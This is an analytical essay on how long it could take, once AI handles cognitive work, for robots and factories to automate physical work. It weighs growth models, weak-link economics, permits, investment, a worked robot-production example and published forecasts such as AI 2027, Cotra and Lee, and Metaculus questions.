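A factor of two comes from making workers more productive. Forethought notes that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. An AI watching through a worker's phone could teach them the best workers' methods. This should work well for diagnosing a faulty pump, which depends mostly on knowledge. It would help less with plastering a wall, which takes practice, and hardly at all on an assembly line that moves at a fixed speed.

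Forethought estimates that running firms better could triple output, because it puts the top firms' productivity at about three times the average. Some of that lead presumably comes from newer equipment or better products, which other firms can't get from advice alone. Binder assumes, much more cautiously, that AI could close a third of the gap between average plants and those at the 90th percentile, which would raise output by only about 17%.

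The last factor of two comes from office workers who move into manual jobs. Twice as many people don't produce twice as much if they have to share the same tools. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* puts the labour elasticity of output at about 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. Twice as many workers, each twice as good, would effectively quadruple labour and raise output by a factor of 4^0.6, or 2.3. Including management brings the total to 2.7 with Binder's figure or 6.9 with Forethought's.

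The lower total may be too low, because the extra people could work nights. A factory that goes from one shift to three can use almost three times as many workers without adding machines. But output also needs materials and energy, and even Binder's planner, with a fully automated economy, can't double the energy supply in under two years. A tenfold rise therefore better describes what the workforce could produce if nothing else limited output.

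Forethought thinks this phase could begin quickly, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace. Many workers would dislike having an AI watch them all day. The phase's biggest effect on the physical lag might come from what the workers build. If former accountants spend two years helping to put up power stations and machine-tool factories, the economy will already have more of the ones it needs when robots arrive.

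### Tasks that only people can do

Binder's model depends entirely on machines being able to do every task. Economists who expect a much longer delay think a few remaining human tasks could hold back all the others.

How much they hold back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of some tasks leave total output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. Suppose machines start doing tasks that account for a share s of the economy, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, while nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

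(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. The effect of automating all of it perfectly depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and other work. With σ at 0.3, their main value, output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half with σ at 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. If 0.3 is right, AI that does all cognitive work will make the economy only a little larger until physical work also becomes more productive.

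This calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, instead let people and equipment move to the tasks that machines can't do. If a share n of tasks remains, and all tasks are equally important, output rises by a factor of

(1 / n)^(1 / (1 − σ))

This is 1/n times the first result, because each remaining task now gets 1/n times the people and equipment.

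| Share of tasks remaining | σ | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if people and equipment move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 0.33 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The last column is too high in practice, since it assumes that a former accountant can rewire a house as well as an electrician. But even the increases in the column before it would be large if they happened within a decade. An eightfold rise over eight years would mean growth of about 30% a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Over twenty years, it would mean about 11% a year. They accept that weak links could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people still did a quarter of tasks and σ were a third, though they consider both numbers pessimistic.

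Nobody has a good measurement of σ, which represents how easily one task replaces another. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, which are higher than Jones and Tonetti's main value, but those estimates are of a different quantity, how easily capital replaces labour across the economy.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones reaches this view while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

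The dates deserve little confidence. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is also still changing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier version in which a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100.

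Coey mainly objects that the model spreads innovation over all tasks, whereas companies would aim it at the bottlenecks, where it would earn most. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers can grow with investment, and letting machines help people with the remaining tasks. He admits that he hasn't built a model with these features. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers.

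History gives the economists some support. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that machines have been replacing dockworkers, factory hands and human calculators for more than a century, while American growth has stayed at about 2% a year, even though companies always had good reason to automate the most expensive remaining jobs. Besiroglu replied that each earlier machine automated only a small piece of work, often after costly changes to everything around it, whereas sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once.

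Physical work is an obvious candidate for the last bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu call the difficulty of automating some tasks, such as those that need general-purpose robotics, one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. They still think this difficulty is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and that full automation would plausibly take at most about 30 to 40 years from AI's first large economic effects. Automating the last tasks would also bring the biggest gains, because those tasks would no longer limit output in the rest of the economy.

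Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers what happens if humans keep doing some essential physical tasks for a very long time. His numerical example gives 92 years before machines can take over physical work, but he mistakenly enters an estimate of the world's AI computing power per second as the total for a year. With the correct units, his assumptions give about six years. Neither number is a forecast, because the example has only about half a million workers and assumes that computing power grows by just 22% a year.

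The physical lag depends heavily on which tasks remain unautomated. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would limit how much better off people become, but it wouldn't stop robots from building more robots. The output of steel, electricity and machines could multiply while national income grew slowly because, as Clancy notes, goods that become very cheap make up little of the total value of output. Machines could then do most physical work without explosive economic growth.

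A shortage of electricians would matter much more, because factories and power stations need wiring. But if machines did 95% of the work in construction, today's workforce could in principle build twenty times as much by doing only the other 5%. That allows more than four doublings, which would take about a decade at the speeds Binder considers plausible. The workers would have to learn the remaining jobs, but industry could still go through its first rapid expansion while relying on people for a few tasks.

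### Permits and safety rules

Clancy expects AI to run into "a billion little bottlenecks", many of them legal. New buildings need planning permission and often an environmental assessment. Drones need clearance to fly, and plumbers and engineers need licences. He thinks governments will eventually adapt these rules, but slowly, because most changes have to go through ordinary democratic politics.

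Besiroglu answers that the potential gains would create powerful incentives to remove or get around restrictions. He adds that the cost of training an AI model falls by roughly 60% a year, so enforcing a ban would soon require extraordinary surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu compare such restrictions to England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and England eventually gave up.

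These replies work better for software than for heavy industry, because a company can't hide a power station the way it might hide an AI model. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear energy than like nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped the weapons from spreading. For factories and power plants, nuclear energy seems the closer comparison. Competition between countries is a better reason to expect change, because a government that delays its own factories can't stop a rival from building. The physical lag could then be several years shorter in a permissive country than in a strict one.

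Waiting for permits may slow growth less than slow construction does. In Binder's model, adding half a year to construction adds about a year and a half to the first doubling, partly because materials sit unproductively in unfinished buildings. A permit application ties up no materials, and a company can apply for ten sites at once, long before it needs them. If every application takes two years, growth might therefore be delayed by two years once, rather than by two years for each wave of factories. The delay becomes much worse if officials can handle only a fixed number of cases. If a regulator approves only 20 power stations a year, capacity grows by the same amount every year, however fast robots can build.

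Safety checks could create a similar limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of having people verify AI's work, not the cost of automation. If a human inspector must approve every weld in a boiler, the number of inspectors limits the number of boilers. This problem should be easier to solve in manufacturing than in law or management, because instruments can measure a weld, but governments would still have to accept the instrument's reading in place of an inspector's signature.

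Companies may also keep people in charge even when the law doesn't require it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI systems don't reliably do what their owners want, firms will hesitate to deploy them or will insist on human supervision. In their calculations, this has the same effect as leaving some tasks to humans. They think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but say it makes the idea of humans keeping 25% of tasks seem less far-fetched.

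### How fast firms would adopt the machines

Firms can take decades to make good use of a new technology. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920. Many early users replaced one large steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole factory, which often meant waiting for a new building.

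Epoch AI expects AI to take over jobs gradually, over several years or even decades, before economic growth speeds up greatly. Each wave would visibly replace many workers, so public opinion, and perhaps the rules, would change along the way. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. An estimate that low doesn't fit a world in which AI can already do nearly all cognitive work, so it is more relevant to when the physical lag starts than to how long it lasts.

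A capable robot might spread faster than the electric motor did. Besiroglu expects that an AI that can do everything a person does would require fewer expensive changes to existing processes, and a humanoid robot can use the same doors, ladders and tools as the worker it replaces. But early models will do only some of a worker's tasks, so managers would first have to redivide jobs between robots and people.

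New firms could also grow without waiting for old ones to automate. In Binder's simple model, the economy doubles in under nine years even if it puts only 1% of its output into the automated sector. Most companies could ignore robots during that time, as long as a few reinvested everything they made. The comparison with electric motors doesn't account for this possibility, because motors couldn't build more factories by themselves. The few adopters would still need land, permits and parts, which the rest of the economy supplies slowly.

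### Whether investors would pay for it

Binder's middle case requires people to save up to half of output. The United States now invests about 18%, and even China, with its unusually high rate, invests only about 40%. With no lags, utilities still double in under six years if people consume 80% of output, so modest saving slows the transition but doesn't stop it. Binder doesn't predict the saving rate. Competition between countries could raise it, and attractive new consumer goods could lower it.

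Erdil and Besiroglu approach the question through the cost of a digital worker. In their model, the stock of workers and machines grows by more than 30% a year if

cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output invested. They estimate that enough computing power to match a person costs about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be sufficient. If machines wear out quickly, they think it might take 40%.

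That cost leaves out the robot's body. A $30,000 body raises the total to $45,000 and the required investment to 43% of output. But a robot that runs day and night does the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, which cuts the cost per worker to about $11,000 and the required share to 16%. The investment therefore remains affordable with robot bodies included, provided that the robots work around the clock and computing is as cheap as the estimate assumes.

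Even with enough savings, companies may not be able to build factories fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, so explosive growth would require only twice China's peak rate, and AI would help achieve it. But China could buy machines from richer countries and copy proven methods. If the whole world tries to expand at once, there are no other countries to supply the equipment.

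Investors would probably hesitate most over projects that take longest to earn back their cost. A robot that pays for itself within weeks or months is easy to justify buying, even if a better model comes out next year. A power station may need decades, and its owner has to worry that cheaper panels or a change in the law will make it worthless before then. Utilities are already the slowest industry in Binder's model, so hesitation to invest in them would delay the whole transition, even if buyers wanted every robot the factories could make.

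## Combining the delays into one forecast

Adding up the delays from the previous sections would overstate the physical lag, because some of them can overlap. Project planners look for the critical path, the longest chain of stages in which each has to wait for the one before. The project takes at least as long as that chain, so shortening a stage outside it doesn't make the project finish sooner.

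Suppose a company needs two years to develop a capable robot and one year to build the factory. The two stages take three years if it finishes the robot before it starts building, but only two if it builds during the second year of development. But if a large transformer for the factory takes two and a half years to arrive, the factory can't open before then, even if the stages overlap.

A company that builds a factory before its robot works is betting that the design won't change much. Governments made a similar bet in 2020, when they paid companies to produce COVID vaccines before the trials had finished. Suppose, for illustration, that the factory's equipment costs $6 billion and fits only one design, and that opening a year sooner is worth $5 billion. The company gains $5 billion if the design survives but loses the $6 billion spent on equipment if it needs a major redesign, so building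 early makes money on average if the chance of a major redesign is below about 45%.

Stages that run side by side can still cause delays, because all of them have to finish. If the robot, the gear supply and the power connection each have an even chance of being ready within two years, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight.

### A worked example

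The inputs in this example are illustrative. The clock starts when AI can do nearly all cognitive work and stops when factories have built a billion capable robots, again as a crude stand-in for machines doing most physical work. The first factories make a million robots a year by the end of ramp-up, and output then grows at a steady rate. If yearly output starts at N₀ and doubles every d years, and no robots wear out, building a total of S robots takes

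t = d × log₂(1 + S × ln 2 / (N₀ × d))

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a capable robot | 0.5 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Building the first factories | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Ramp-up to a million robots a year | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Growth to a billion robots | 5.2 years | 9.4 years | 16.9 years |
| **Total, one stage after another** | **6.7 years** | **13.4 years** | **25.9 years** |

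The growth row assumes that output doubles every 6 months in the fast case, 12 in the middle case and 24 in the slow case. Building the first factories while engineers are still developing the robot would save half a year, one year and two years, respectively.

The fast and slow totals are more extreme than any single input in them. If each of the four fast inputs had a one-in-ten chance of coming true, and they were independent, the chance of all four coming true would be one in 10,000. They aren't really independent, because an AI good enough to develop the robot in six months would probably speed up the factories as well.

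The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. It also gives totals for a much smaller goal of ten million robots.

| Input changed | Total to ten million robots | Total to a billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 years | 13.4 years |
| Robot development | 5.5 to 10.0 years | 11.9 to 16.4 years |
| Factory building | 6.5 to 8.0 years | 12.9 to 14.4 years |
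| Ramp-up | 6.5 to 8.0 years | 12.9 to 14.4 years |
| Doubling time | 5.9 to 8.3 years | 9.2 to 20.9 years |

The doubling time matters most for a billion robots, where it changes the total delay by almost 12 years. For ten million robots, which take only about three years of growth in the middle case, development time matters more. Studying robot hands and training data is therefore more useful for predicting the first visible effects on industry, while studying how fast suppliers and power stations can multiply is more useful for predicting the whole physical delay.

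If the first wave of factories made ten million robots a year instead of one million, it would save 3.3 years in the middle case. But that would require about 20 plants the size of car factories and 20 times today's supply of planetary reducers, so the stages before growth would probably take longer.

### What each forecasting method can bound

Reference classes show how fast real industries have grown. In the fastest of Denain and Rivière's cases, American synthetic rubber, output doubled about every five and a half months, so the six-month doubling time in the example has a precedent. At that pace, an industry grows about a hundredfold in three years. But going from a million robots a year to a billion in existence takes about a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, and none of the wartime cases lasted long enough to show whether an industry can sustain that pace.

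Counting parts gives a ceiling on production at present supply. For example, today's supply of planetary reducers would allow 500,000 humanoids a year. The count is most useful for the first two or three years, before new suppliers can open. After that, the ceiling depends on how fast suppliers grow, which the count doesn't measure. The count also leaves out any part that nobody checked.

In Binder's reproduction model, a fully automated economy in emergency operation doubles about every 14 months, assuming construction lags but no consumption. That rate is too fast for the years when people still do many of the jobs, and could be too slow once AI has improved the machines. The number of robots can also grow faster than the economy for a while, because robots start as a tiny part of it.

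Physical limits give only a minimum delay. Binder's solar power system would take 16 days to double, so an economy that relied on this design would need at least 160 days to double ten times and grow a thousandfold. A better design would lower that minimum.

These methods can be applied in sequence. If robot output doubled every seven months, roughly the wartime pace, until it reached ten million a year, and every 14 months after that, the growth stage would take 8.8 years, close to the 9.4 years in the middle case. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that a one-year doubling time is a reasonable middle value.

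### Estimating how long one technology would take

These methods don't help much in estimating how long it would take to develop a robot that doesn't exist yet. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed a way to make such estimates, in response to claims like Cotra's that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably need only "a year or two" to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules). Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research. It is less sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such technologies, because hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the technologies are to develop.

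Under the proposal, a researcher first defines a technology concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. The researcher then states assumptions about AI, such as that each AI worker can replace a remote employee and needs one H100, a widely used AI chip. Other assumptions might cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Finally, the researcher estimates how much time or what resources those workers would need. Repeating the estimate with different assumptions shows which of them matter.

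The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, in which people use known science to work out in detail how someone could build a future technology. In 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how fast a rocket can go:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen produces exhaust at around 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start with about 12 kilograms for every kilogram that escapes, ignoring air resistance and gravity during the burn. With gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at around one kilometre a second, it would need more than 70,000 kilograms. So, long before anyone built such an engine, Tsiolkovsky could tell which kind of fuel might work.

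Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early when he proposed using three satellites at fixed points above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals almost worldwide. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg went much further, combining a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe.

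These precedents are better evidence that a technology is possible than of when it will arrive. For example, no one could have derived the 41-year wait from Tsiolkovsky's equation. Epoch AI acknowledges that this kind of work is more about finding a plausible path than giving a date, but the last step of its proposal is to estimate a length of time. It also acknowledges that it chose successful examples and that the record might look worse with the failures included.

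Epoch AI argues that economists who study the effects of advanced AI mostly focus on economic growth, which can be a poor guide to particular technologies. Even if world output grew a hundredfold, it wouldn't be clear whether anyone could upload a brain or reach another star.

A harder objection is that nobody knows what superintelligence will be like, so predicting what it could do is like a beginner predicting a chess grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests first estimating what a billion AIs could do if each were as good as the top human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. The estimate gives only an upper limit on the time smarter AIs should need. If the expert-level AIs would take thirty years, smarter ones might still take three. Epoch AI says that such a result would at least focus the debate on which abilities would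 shorten the time.

A robot hand would be a more useful subject than a starship for estimating the physical lag. Suppose each version of a hand takes three months to design, two to make and seven to test for wear, and the fifth version is good enough. Development then takes five years. AI that designs each version in a few days would cut this to about three years and nine months. If AI's better judgement also made the second version good enough, the total would fall to 18 months. If engineers could also shorten the wear test to one month, it would fall to six months. These numbers are invented, but engineers could replace them with records from real hands. They could then argue about whether AI would need five versions or two, which is a much narrower question than how powerful superintelligence would be.

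### *AI 2027* and its authors' later scenario

Few people have published a forecast of the whole physical lag, but several have forecast large parts of it. The best-known of these forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and most of the economy is automated by about 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

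In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones where governments waive the usual rules and AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move there to build factories, and AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster. These assumptions remove most of the delays from permits, cautious investors and slow adoption.

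*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, whose author co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. In *AI 2027*, AI research doesn't have to wait for factories, so superintelligence exists before most of the robots do and can manage the whole industrial expansion.

The scenario assumes that this makes the conversion of factories about five times as fast as in the Second World War, though it describes this estimate as very uncertain. It supports the one-year doubling time with a calculation about Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. The plant produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and, judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, probably weighs well under a million tons itself. It therefore makes more than its own weight in less than a year. But the calculation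 leaves out the weight of the other factories that supply the plant's steel, glass and many of its parts.

In the scenario, robot production grows extremely fast in 2028. If the world makes 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière assume, output would have to double every two months to reach 12 million a year by the end of 2028. The scenario doesn't require all of the robots to be humanoids, which would make that growth easier to achieve. Kokotajlo had been much more optimistic in his January 2025 reply to Todd, which put output at a billion humanoids a year one year after superintelligence, more than 80 times the scenario's 12 million.

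His group, the AI Futures Project, published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do and isn't a prediction. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with limits on AI and robot production, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average doubling time of 16 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive two years later than in the first scenario. This delays the start of the physical lag but doesn't by itself make the lag longer.

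### Cotra, Lee and other forecasts

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI that needs no human input is plausible within five to ten years. In her debate with Lee in Asterisk, she puts the chance of this within ten years at more than half. She counts from today and expects companies to automate physical and cognitive work in parallel. If they do, robots will already be partly developed by the time AI can do office work, and the remaining delay could be short. In February 2026, she told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that there is a pretty good chance the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers.

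Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. He also estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots, which is easier to compare with the other estimates.

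His caution comes partly from reporting on the delivery company Starship. Six years before the debate, its sidewalk robots seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and low profits slowed them down. This is only one case, and a delivery robot is worth far less than one that can do most manual jobs, but it shows that a machine can work for years before it becomes the basis of a good business.

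Lee also asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip plants if all their workers vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks it could take decades, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs, since automating them is profitable, and that an intelligent enough system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her second point depends on quick trials, but each batch of chips takes about three months to make.

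The online essay *The Autofac Era* comes closest to forecasting the whole lag. It predicts that AI will be able to do almost all mental work within three years and almost all physical work one to two years later, and attributes the gap to worker resistance and the time needed to manufacture robots. One to two years is plausible for developing the robot, but much too short for replacing billions of workers at any growth rate in the worked example.

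Binder's transition model measures yet another interval. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, energy production doubles within roughly four years of full automation.

| Forecast | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence | A million robots a month | About 1 year |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | Superintelligence | Most of the economy automated | 1 to 2 years |
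| Kokotajlo's reply to Todd, January 2025 | Superintelligence | A billion humanoids a year | About 1 year |
| *The Autofac Era* | AI able to do almost all mental work | AI able to do almost all physical work | 1 to 2 years |
| Todd, 2025 | Car plants start converting | A billion robots a year | Under 5 years |
| Denain and Rivière, April 2026 | Capable robots and a surge in demand | 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | 3 years |
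| *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, 2026 | Full automation | Twice the energy production | About 4 years |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Publication | Self-sufficient AI | 5 to 10 years |
| Lee in Asterisk, 2026 | Working prototype | 100 million to a billion robots | 10 to 20 years |

*AI 2027* and Denain and Rivière both reach around ten million robots a year, but *AI 2027* allows one year for this and Denain and Rivière allow three. The real gap is wider, because the year in *AI 2027* also includes designing the robots. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers, so the disagreement is largely about how much superintelligent managers could speed up factories and suppliers.

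Lee is less pessimistic about growth than his 50-year median suggests. If factory building and ramp-up take a year each, as in the middle case, reaching a billion robots 10 to 20 years after the prototype requires output to double at intervals of between ten months and just over two years. Binder's figures for emergency operation, 14 months without consumption and 26 months with it, cover much of the same range. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore come from developing the prototype and automating the last few jobs. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, which would be enough to end the physical lag as defined here.

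Cotra and Lee would both watch how many robots are being made. Lee would change his mind if humanoids became cheap, repairable and numerous sooner than he expects, even if their hands worked poorly. Cotra wants graphs of robot production and of how well robot hands work, along with a count of the people needed to keep today's AI systems running, which she guesses is in the tens of millions.

### Surveys and forecasting questions

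Economists expect much less than any of these forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them about a rapid scenario for 2030 in which robots can find their way around any home, work faster and more reliably than people, and do every task in autonomous factories. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to reality. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year if it happened, compared with 2.5% otherwise. At 3.5%, the economy would double in 20 years and be 25% larger in 2050 than in the ordinary forecast.

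Doubling in 20 years is hard to reconcile with factories that need no workers, unless firms adopt robots slowly or people keep doing essential tasks elsewhere. The survey shows that many economists would expect decades of fairly normal growth even after capable robots appeared, but it doesn't directly forecast the physical lag because it measured expectations for national income, not physical output.

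Epoch AI has also published a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The Metaculus user exmateriae posted the announcement and many of the site's robotics questions. In mid-October 2026, the forecasters' combined estimates included:

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
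| When can commercially available robots build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |

On a separate question, Metaculus forecasters give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks will cost $20,000 by 2030. This is easier to achieve than a capable robot at that price, since a cheap machine might learn only simple tasks or learn them badly.

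The first three questions in the table are about when robots will be able to do certain tasks, not how many robots there will be, so they bear on the robot-development stage of the worked example. Of the three tasks, building a house is the closest to general manual work, and the forecasters expect it about two and a half years after building a computer. Only a few dozen people answered each question, so a handful of new forecasts could move the dates.

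Together, the estimates also suggest that investors will fund factories before robots are fully capable. The forecasters think it more likely than not that someone will start a $500 billion manufacturing project before 2031, more than a year before they expect robots to be able to build a small house. Factory building would then overlap with the last stage of robot development, and whoever paid for the project would bear the risk that the design changes.
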